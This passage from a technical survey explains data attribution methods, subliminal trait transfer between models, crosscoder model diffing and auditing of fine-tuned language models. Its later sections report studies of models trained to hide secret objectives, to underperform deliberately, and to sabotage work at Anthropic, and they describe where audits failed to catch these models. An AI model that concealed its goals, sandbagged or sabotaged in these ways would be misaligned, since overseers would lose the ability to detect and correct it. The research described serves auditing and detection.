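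*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if one removed or reweighted a training example. Reweighting example $i$ means multiplying its loss by a factor $a_i$ during training. A factor of 1 leaves the example as it was, 2 makes it count double and 0 removes it. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) write $f(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ for the output of the model trained with these factors. The influence of example $i$ is the change in $f$ that results from changing $a_i$.

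### Influence in the one-weight network

With such a factor, the training step of the one-weight network becomes $w \leftarrow w + 0.5\,a\,(y-w)$. Starting at 0 and training on 2 and then 4 gives

$$f(a_1,a_2)=a_1+2a_2-\tfrac12\,a_1a_2$$

With both factors at 1, the weight ends at 2.5 as before. Removing the 2 lowers it to 2, and removing the 4 lowers it to 1.

A datum's influence also depends on its place in the training order. Raising the first datum by 1 adds 0.25 to the final weight, while raising the second by 1 adds 0.5. If the network trains on 2 and then 4, removing the 2 changes the final weight by 0.5. If it trains on 4 and then 2, removing the 2 changes nothing, because the weight is already 2 by then.

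The last term of the formula means that influences do not add up. Removing the 2 has an effect of 0.5 and removing the 4 has an effect of 1.5, but removing both has an effect of 2.5 rather than 2. Redundant data can make this gap much wider. If 50 documents repeat the same wrong dose and any ten are enough for the model to learn it, removing one makes no difference. Testing one document at a time would show no effect for any of the 50, so an investigator has to test groups as well as single examples.

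### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang, who also made the invisibly altered training image, applied them to neural networks in 2017. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used them on language models with up to 52 billion weights. For a model trained on $n$ examples, the estimated effect of removing example $z$ on some output $\phi$ is

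$$\Delta\phi\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$ lists the slopes of the example's loss at the trained weights $\theta$, and $\nabla\phi(\theta)$ lists the slopes of the output. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so removing one example moves the weights very little.

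The classical derivation assumes that training has minimised the loss, and that the loss is strongly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. If the one-weight network trains on both data until the average loss stops falling, its weight settles at their mean, 3, whatever their order. The slope for the datum 4 is −1 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 4 will lower the weight by 0.5. The weight would actually fall by 1, to 2. The estimate is poor only because the 4 is half the dataset. With 100 data, it would be within 1% of the true change.

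But the two-step run stopped at 2.5, before reaching the minimum. The slope for the datum 2 is 0.5 there, so the formula predicts that removing the 2 would raise the weight by 0.25. Removing it actually lowers the weight by 0.5. The estimate has the wrong sign because the formula uses only the final state, where the weight is above 2 and the datum would pull it down. When training used the datum, the weight was at 0 and the datum pulled it up.

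Convexity fails in the two-weight network. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives a loss of zero, so the solutions form a curve instead of a point. The loss is flat along that curve, so $H$ has no inverse. Researchers can make $H$ invertible by adding a small constant to the curvature, but this also changes what the formula estimates. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the assumptions of convexity and convergence rarely hold in modern deep learning.

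### Following the training path

An alternative uses the recorded sequence of states. TracIn, an early method of this kind, multiplies the slopes of a training example by those of a test example at saved checkpoints to measure how well they line up. It then adds up these products, weighted by the learning rate, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes. Applied to each step of the one-weight run, this method would credit the 2 with moving the weight by 1 and the 4 with moving it by 1.5. The signs are right, but the method overstates the influence of the 2 because the later step halved the effect of the earlier one.

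Fuller methods keep track of such later effects. The estimate that Deng and colleagues start from, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives the effect of removing example $z$ from step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps:

$$\Delta\phi\approx\epsilon_t\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\epsilon_sH_s\big)\right]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

The right-hand end of the formula is the push the example gave at the time. Each factor in brackets describes how one later step shrank, stretched or turned that push. In the one-weight network, a later step multiplies the push by $1-0.5=0.5$. For the datum 2 the estimate is $0.5\times0.5\times(0-2)=-0.5$, which is exactly right.

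This version assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with AdamW, so Deng and colleagues derived a version that also follows AdamW's running averages. They compared both versions' estimates with the measured effect of leaving one example out of one training step. At the lowest learning rates they tried, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. At the highest rate for the Llama model, it reached only 0.28. Errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of training steps that remain, because each step adds another approximation.

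Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids approximating the individual steps. It starts from the finished model and works backwards through the saved states and batches. At each step, it tracks how much a small change to any weight or stored optimizer value would alter the final output. It uses these sensitivities to calculate how much each example in the batch contributed, and then to calculate the sensitivities for the step before. Adding up an example's contributions across all steps gives the exact derivative of $f$ with respect to that example's factor. The method still relies on the assumption that the effect of reducing an example's factor stays proportional to the reduction, up to removing the example entirely.

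### Testing attribution by retraining

Researchers can check a method's predictions about how removing training data would change a model's output. They delete a random share of the data, retrain the model, and record the actual change. They repeat this for many random subsets, then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and random guessing would average 0.

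MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier with 1% of the data removed, while existing methods scored about 0.25. It scored 0.97 on fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, where existing methods did no better than chance. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results, with 300 retrained models per test. The exact derivatives scored 0.91 on an image classifier and 0.995 on a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. Removing 5% of the data instead of 1% cut the image score to 0.78 but left the language score unchanged. Accuracy should fall somewhat with larger removals, because influences do not add up exactly.

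The method is slow because every output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training. For a small image classifier, a pass takes about 15 minutes on one processor. At the same ratio, tracing one answer through a training process as long as Olmo 3's 56 days would take between five and a half and nine months on the same cluster. Chen and colleagues used fewer passes by having each one measure a weighted mixture of many outputs. However, with 50 passes for 500 outputs, their best scores were only 0.34 for images and 0.39 for text. Doubling the passes raised the scores to 0.45 and 0.55.

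Tracing behaviour through a whole pretraining run is harder still. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tried to trace their ability to solve a new kind of problem to the training data. The models had seen chains of multiplication followed by addition, and the test problems reversed the order. In a model with 86 million weights, the running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but they hardly predicted the effect of retraining, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

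The same method worked well over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million weights, the team attributed 100 steps at a time, at four points before, during and after the model learned the skill. The typical score was at least 0.86 at every point and at least 0.99 at three of them. For language models, the high correlations therefore come from fine-tuning or from short stretches of training. Nobody has shown that exact attribution works across the full pretraining of a large language model.

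Most researchers also lack the resources to find out by retraining. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining from scratch intractable in most practical settings, and its own retraining check covers four test samples. Its main test takes less computation and measures how adding the supposedly influential examples affects the model. But adding and removing examples can give conflicting answers. In the one-weight run that ended at 2.5, training on the 2 again would lower the weight to 2.25, which suggests that the 2 pulls the weight down. Removing the original 2 also lowers the final weight, which suggests that the 2 pulled it up. Other benchmarks test whether a method ranks known supporting texts first, but a text can state a fact without being the reason a model learned it.

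### One run or many

Attribution scores also depend on the randomness of training. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and another popular method, TRAK, give inconsistent scores when the data order changes. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimizer. The correlations between the runs' rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, so a block that ranked high in one run was little or no more likely than any other to rank high in another. One could object that such scores describe accidents of a run rather than anything about the data.

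Ilyas and Engstrom reply that the accidents are part of the question. An investigator who asks why this particular model misbehaved wants to know what would have happened to this model, with its own initial weights and data order, if the data had been different. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore hold both fixed, so that only a change in the data can change the result. The low correlations between runs are then no more of a problem than the datum 2 mattering in one order and not in the other. Answering the question requires the seed, the order and repeatable training, so exact attribution needs the same record as recomputation.

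Even with the randomness fixed, tiny changes to an example's factor can send training to very different solutions, and then no simple formula can predict what removing the example would do. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures have this problem, and that finding a smoother variant can take work. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and measure the influence only of data used after that. This fits with Kwok and colleagues' finding that training is most sensitive at the very beginning, but it leaves the influence of the earliest data unmeasured.

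A developer planning the next model, which will have a new seed and data order, wants to know how the data affect the range of models that training could produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies this question. Suppose the one-weight network trains on 2 and 4 in a random order. It ends at 2.5 or 2, with an average of 2.25. Removing the 4 lowers the average by 1.25, and removing the 2 lowers it by 0.25. Training on 3 and 3 instead would give 2.25 every time, so the choice of data can change how much the results vary without changing their average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions from this approach without assuming convexity. Influence functions may therefore be better suited to questions about many runs than to questions about one.

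Some kinds of data can have stable effects even when single examples do not. In Lee and colleagues' runs, worked examples and basic arithmetic facts consistently made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The team then continued training from the point where the skill was just appearing. The model solved 148 of 200 test problems when they removed random blocks, but none when they removed the same number of blocks of worked examples. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

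*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, and that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. But even a correct list of influential examples only begins an explanation, because someone still has to work out why those examples influenced the model as they did.

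### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. In such cases, reading the influential data does not explain the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only such numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on these sequences without showing it the instruction about the animal, and asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

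Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. Under the settings that gave 50.4%, removing the model's usual standing instruction during testing cut the figure to 12.9%. The figure reached 97.9% when the standing instruction in both fine-tuning and testing identified the model as ChatGPT. There was no effect for dolphins.

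Fine-tuning on any numbers might shift a model's preferences, so researchers compare the students with control models trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used such controls in eight new tasks and found that the preference passed to the student in all of them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites earlier studies in which students acquired more serious traits, such as misaligned behaviour or different attitudes to political figures.

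### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same initial weights. Suppose the teacher has one adjustable weight $w$, which starts at 0, and two outputs. The first is a number, $2w$, and the second is the strength of its preference for owls, $3w$. A developer gives the teacher this preference by raising $w$ to 1, which also changes the number from 0 to 2. A student with the same design and starting weight trains only to match that number. Matching it requires raising $w$ to 1, which also raises the student's preference for owls to 3.

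The number 2 is connected to owls only through the fixed multipliers 2 and 3, which the teacher and student share. If another student's liking for owls were $-3w$, the same training would make it dislike them. In a real network, the initial weights and earlier training determine such connections. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. They did not find transfer between models with different starting points.

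Later work has weakened this condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the teacher and student separately, using small Pythia models with 160 million weights. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students passed this test, and their preference typically exceeded the matching control's by 35.3 percentage points. With the same initial weights but a different order of pretraining data, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. With both different, they were 19% and 0.8 points, although one student gained 61.1 points. Chance alone would very rarely produce so many successes.

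The team had to retrain some of the models for this comparison because the published versions that were supposed to have different initial weights actually had the same ones. A check of the training record could have caught this error.

Shared initial weights therefore help greatly in this experiment but aren't necessary. They seem to matter less when the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token. Tang and colleagues found that, with this kind of training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The results suggest that separately trained models can share some internal links between biases and numbers. That would weaken the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must start alike because they need the same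 links.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on training only a small addition to the model, as LoRA does. Nief and colleagues concluded that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA, because it was strongest for additions of moderate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues observed it with whole-model training. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a forum post, reports the effect for every size of LoRA and for whole-model training, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. LoRA is therefore not essential, but Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect depends on the details of training still holds.

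*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers to the teacher's internal activations, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar shift. When the team cancelled this shift in the teacher while it wrote the training numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. If an animal's shift did not change the original model's stated preference, students did not acquire a preference for that animal either, so researchers can partly predict which traits will transfer.

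### A complete record that nobody can read

An auditor who examined the fine-tuning data of the student model that came to prefer wolves would find 10,000 lists of numbers. The auditor could confirm every training step by recomputing it. They could also show that the numbers caused the preference, in the strict counterfactual sense, by comparing the student with a control trained from the same model by the same procedure on different numbers. But someone who read every line of the record would find nothing about wolves and could not have predicted the result.

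Ranking individual examples would not help much. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, so each probably contributes very little. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the effect comes from a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Finding these positions requires running other teachers on the same text, since a reader cannot tell from the number 482 that a teacher with another favourite animal would have written 487.

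Even the form of the signal varies. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced the effect, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues destroyed the order by replacing every number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used it. Their Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while models from the OLMo family acquired only 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in some set-ups the scores a judge model gives to a student's own answers are enough to pass on a trait, so the data may not contain any text by the teacher.

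People can't read the teacher's instruction in the numbers, but Hu and colleagues recovered it with a method called SALVE, which looks for the instruction that would make the model most likely to write the observed data. SALVE first adjusts a set of internal values until they fit the data well, then has the model put these values into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers. In 18 of 20 trials, the recovered instruction named the right animal. A related method succeeded in 17 trials, and seven more conventional methods succeeded in none. Recovering the instruction required a copy of the model and a search designed for this kind of data.

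SALVE sometimes recovered a trait from data that had failed to pass it on, so a signal in the data does not prove that the student learned from it. If the causal history included the teacher's instructions as well as its output, an auditor would see that somebody had told the teacher to love wolves. But the auditor would also see instructions to love dolphins, which had no effect on Nief and colleagues' students. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. To learn which instruction changed the student, and how, the auditor would still have to compare the student with one trained on other data.

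## Comparing successive states to find what changed

An auditor could read every number sequence that gave a model its preference for wolves without finding the preference. The auditor could instead compare the model before a stretch of training with the model after it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) credits a team at OpenAI with first describing this method, often called model diffing, in 2018. The hope was that safety reviewers could check only what had changed in a new model, as programmers often check only the lines of code that have changed since the last version.

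### Why subtracting the weights says little

Two model states can be compared by subtracting one list of weights from the other, but the result is another list of billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. The largest differences may not be the important ones. In the network whose output is the product of its two weights, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (2, ½) covers a distance of 1.12 and leaves the output at 1, while moving them to (1.1, 1.1) covers a distance of only 0.14 but raises the output to 1.21. The effect of changing one weight also depends on the other. Adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the output by 0.1 if the second weight is 1, but has no effect if the second weight is 0.

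*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) cites evidence that fine-tuned models stay close to their originals in weights, even though fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal. This similarity helps an investigator establish that one model descends from another, but not determine what the new model has learned.

Researchers therefore usually run both models on the same text and compare their activations. They prefer to compare features rather than neurons, because several features can share a neuron. But if they train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, they get two dictionaries of features and have to work out which entries match.

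### A shared dictionary of features

Lindsey and colleagues' solution is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. For each text $x$, it takes in the activations of models A and B at the same layer, $h^A$ and $h^B$, and computes a single list of feature strengths $f_j(x)$. Each feature $j$ has two directions, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$, which are the lists of numbers that it contributes to each model's activations. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder's reconstructions are

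$$\hat h^{A}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{A}\qquad \hat h^{B}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{B}$$

and its training minimises

$$\|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2+\|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2+\alpha\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\big)$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each model. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes active features, which pushes most strengths to zero so that a few features describe any given text.

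If a feature is useful only for reconstructing model B, a direction for model A would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore sort the features by relative length:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^B\|-\|d_j^A\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|,\|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

A score near 1 suggests that only model B has the feature, a score near 0 suggests that only model A has it, and a score near ½ suggests that both do.

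Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. The shared features almost always had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the directions were barely related or even opposed, which may mean that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Some of the model-specific features were easy to interpret, but most were not, and the team presented the comparison as preliminary.

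### False differences and their corrections

Minder and colleagues showed that many features look specific to one model only because of the penalty. Suppose that a feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is present, and that its true length is 1 in the chat model but only 0.1 in the base model. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, training sets the base model's length $d$ to minimize $(0.1-d)^2+0.3d$. The minimum is at $d=0$, because lengthening the direction adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error. The chat model's length is 0.85, so the feature gets a score of 1 and appears to be new, although the base model already had a weak version of it.

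The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features. The penalty is exactly the same for one feature with a direction in each model as for two features that always activate together, one for each model, so training doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only features whose directions matched perfectly.

To detect such cases, they measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature was present in the base model's activations. They checked both the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where a shrunken feature would show up, and the part that other features had reconstructed, where a split feature would show up. In a comparison of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features failed this test.

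The remedy was to replace the penalty with a fixed budget of about 100 active features at a time. The budget doesn't force weak directions to zero, and it discourages duplicate features because they take up places that other features could use. Most of the chat-only features this version found were genuine, and many were easy to interpret. One fired when the user stated something false, and others responded to different reasons for refusing a request.

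Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features mattered. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far this moved its predictions from normal. Adding the chat model's version of every feature closed 59% of the gap over full responses, and 78% near the start of a response. Near the start, adding only the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. Over full responses, though, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as its features did. The method also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different texts, which seriously limits its use for reconstructing a model's history.

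Other designs are meant to make features specific to one model easier to find. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's directions there at zero. The design imposes these zeros, so they are not evidence that the other model lacks the concept, and the reserved features still need a separate test. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report another difficulty, that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and mix several meanings.

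### Following features through pretraining

A crosscoder can compare more than two states. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Each feature had one vector per checkpoint, and they used the vector's length to track how strongly the feature was present at that checkpoint.

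Some features existed from the start because of the random initial weights, and slowly faded. Most others began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Around then, the directions of most features also became nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. After that the directions turned only gradually, and most features lasted for most of the checkpoints. Before step 1,000, the models had mainly learned how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs. By then, the loss was close to the lowest that these frequencies alone allow.

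Simple features tended to appear first. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help continue a repeated sequence, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But across 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation between a feature's complexity, as rated by a language model, and when the feature was strongest was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

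Ge and colleagues also linked features to subject-verb agreement. To predict "are" after "The teachers near the desk", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and where they end. At each checkpoint, removing a few dozen features disrupted the skill, and keeping only a few dozen preserved it. Three different features contributed most at different times, so the model's method kept changing even after it had begun to solve the problem. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found something similar in a Pythia model with a billion weights. Early features detected particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans", and later ones detected whole grammatical categories. The features kept changing after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

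All this assumes that length is a good measure of a feature's presence. Ge and colleagues checked the assumption with separate classifiers, but *fmxcoders* gives a reason for caution. In crosscoders that cover several layers of one model, features appeared from their lengths to be spread evenly over the layers, but an average of only one or two layers drove each feature.

### Grokking, a transition explained almost completely

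Researchers have gone much further with one small network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in a network that learned addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2, but with 113 hours instead of 12. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but got nearly all the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it rather suddenly began to get the others right too.

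By taking the finished network apart, they found that it turns each number into angles on several circles and combines the angles using identities from trigonometry. To add $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes five values that the network settled on during training. For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. One cosine alone would be a poor guide, because some wrong answers would score 0.998. But an answer that comes this close for one value of $k$ does worse for others, so the sum picks out the right one.

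Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and find out when it had formed. They calculated the loss using only the five cosines, and this loss began to fall well before the network improved on unseen sums. They also removed the five cosines and tested the network on the sums it had trained on. That loss rose as the network came to rely less on memorised answers. By these measures, the network memorised for about 1,400 steps and then built the algorithm gradually until about step 9,400, with almost no visible benefit. Over the next few thousand steps, weight decay, a part of the training rule that steadily shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply at the end of what had been a slow change in the weights.

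This success has been hard to repeat with language models. Modular addition has an exact one-line formula, and the researchers could test every possible input, but nobody has a formula for giving good medical advice. Nanda and colleagues also had to understand the finished network before they could define their measures, so the measures could not have given advance warning while a run's outcome was still unknown. An algorithm found in one network also may not apply to another trained on the same task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes learn to do modular addition in a different way.

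### Detecting stages from the geometry of the loss

Developmental interpretability tries to find the stages of training without first knowing what the network is learning. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights do the same job. The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Take a trained state and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume $V$ of this region shrinks roughly as

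$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss with two weights, the region is a small ellipse whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. In the network that multiplies its two weights, the solutions form a curve, and the region is a thin strip along it. The strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is ½. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 divides the ellipse's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10. The second network has two weights, but near a solution only one direction of change affects the loss. A lower coefficient therefore indicates a simpler solution, one that needs less precise weights.

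Researchers estimate the coefficient at each checkpoint by making many small random moves around the current weights and recording how much the loss rises, then plot the estimates over training. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this in 2024 for a small two-layer language model, and placed the boundaries between stages where the coefficient stopped rising or falling. Other tests suggested that the model learned pairs of words first, then longer phrases, and later how to continue repeated sequences. Ge and colleagues observed a similar order in the features of much larger models.

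The method can reveal a reorganisation that doesn't show up in the loss curve, because two states with the same loss can have very different surroundings. But a single number per checkpoint shows only when a change happened, so researchers still have to examine features or behaviour to find out what changed.

### Traces of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, and it can leave surprisingly plain traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder and several of the same colleagues, examined 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, some by the team and some by other researchers. Some had learned false facts, others gave bad advice, and others played a game in which they hid a secret word.

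The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, not selected for relevance to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations across the texts. To interpret each average, they identified the words it most resembled. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed.

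One of the 33 was a model from the original study of subliminal learning, which had acquired a preference for cats by training on numbers. The words closest to its average difference included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the team exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about coffee for cat lovers. Comparing the two states therefore made it easy to find a trait that no reader could find in the data.

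The team gave these results to an AI agent, let it send up to five prompts to both models, and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. Its descriptions of the details received good grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without the results.

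These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example had the same theme, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. When the team removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose, and in two of three models the loss on unrelated text fell. The team also retrained some of the models with one unrelated example for every ten on the theme, which weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad purpose. Ordinary training to turn a base model into a chat model left few or no traces. Commercial models have usually been trained on a wide variety of tasks, so the 91% is a poor guide to how well the method would work on them.

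Comparing outputs can work better when the fine-tuning data are mixed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ran both models on ordinary text and listed the next tokens whose probability fine-tuning had raised most. It then counted how often each token appeared on these lists. When the data contained up to two unrelated examples for every one on the theme, an agent gave better answers using these counts than using the activation differences.

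Kocher and colleagues also tried a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI systems that grade answers prefer, and then trained to hide them. The most boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. They included "chocolate", since one belief was that graders favour recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language. Using Spanish or multilingual texts revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. These leads are useful, but Kocher and colleagues knew the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would still have to discover that the belief was about penalising a particular feature of the language.

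### Tests of discovering what a model learned

The fairest way to judge such methods is to give investigators a model whose training they know nothing about. In one such test in 2025, three of four teams uncovered the hidden objective of a model trained on these false beliefs about graders. In another, which Kocher and colleagues describe, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and they classified only one correctly.

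*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, contains 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and has had extra training not to admit it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run was a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

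Tools that look inside the model helped less. For the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. Sometimes the investigator failed to use good evidence that a tool had produced. The investigators had no before-and-after comparison of the kind that worked so well on narrow fine-tuning, so these results are more informative about inspecting one state than about comparing two.

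Such tests also depend on the model actually having the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with the collection. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may not be at fault.

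*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons directly. It took the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed for putting activations into words and applied it to the difference between two models' activations. For most of the models that hid a secret word, the descriptions contained the word, even though the fine-tuned model had not written anything.

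The method did less well on three models whose fine-tuning on bad advice had made them misbehave more generally. On a scale from 1 to 5, agents using the descriptions averaged 2.67, compared with 3.55 for agents using the simpler activation differences and 1.80 for agents that could only send prompts. The descriptions usually began with the style of the text, such as "blog-style article", and the agents mistook this for the main finding. The method worked on lightly fine-tuned models but failed on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly of computer code. For a change that large, researchers would have to train a new describer.

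*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's blind trial of its own pre-release checks. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company, and added two harmless versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor had two hours to tell them apart, and classified all five correctly. On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it by averaging over thousands of conversations. The trial was relatively easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

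### From a difference to its cause

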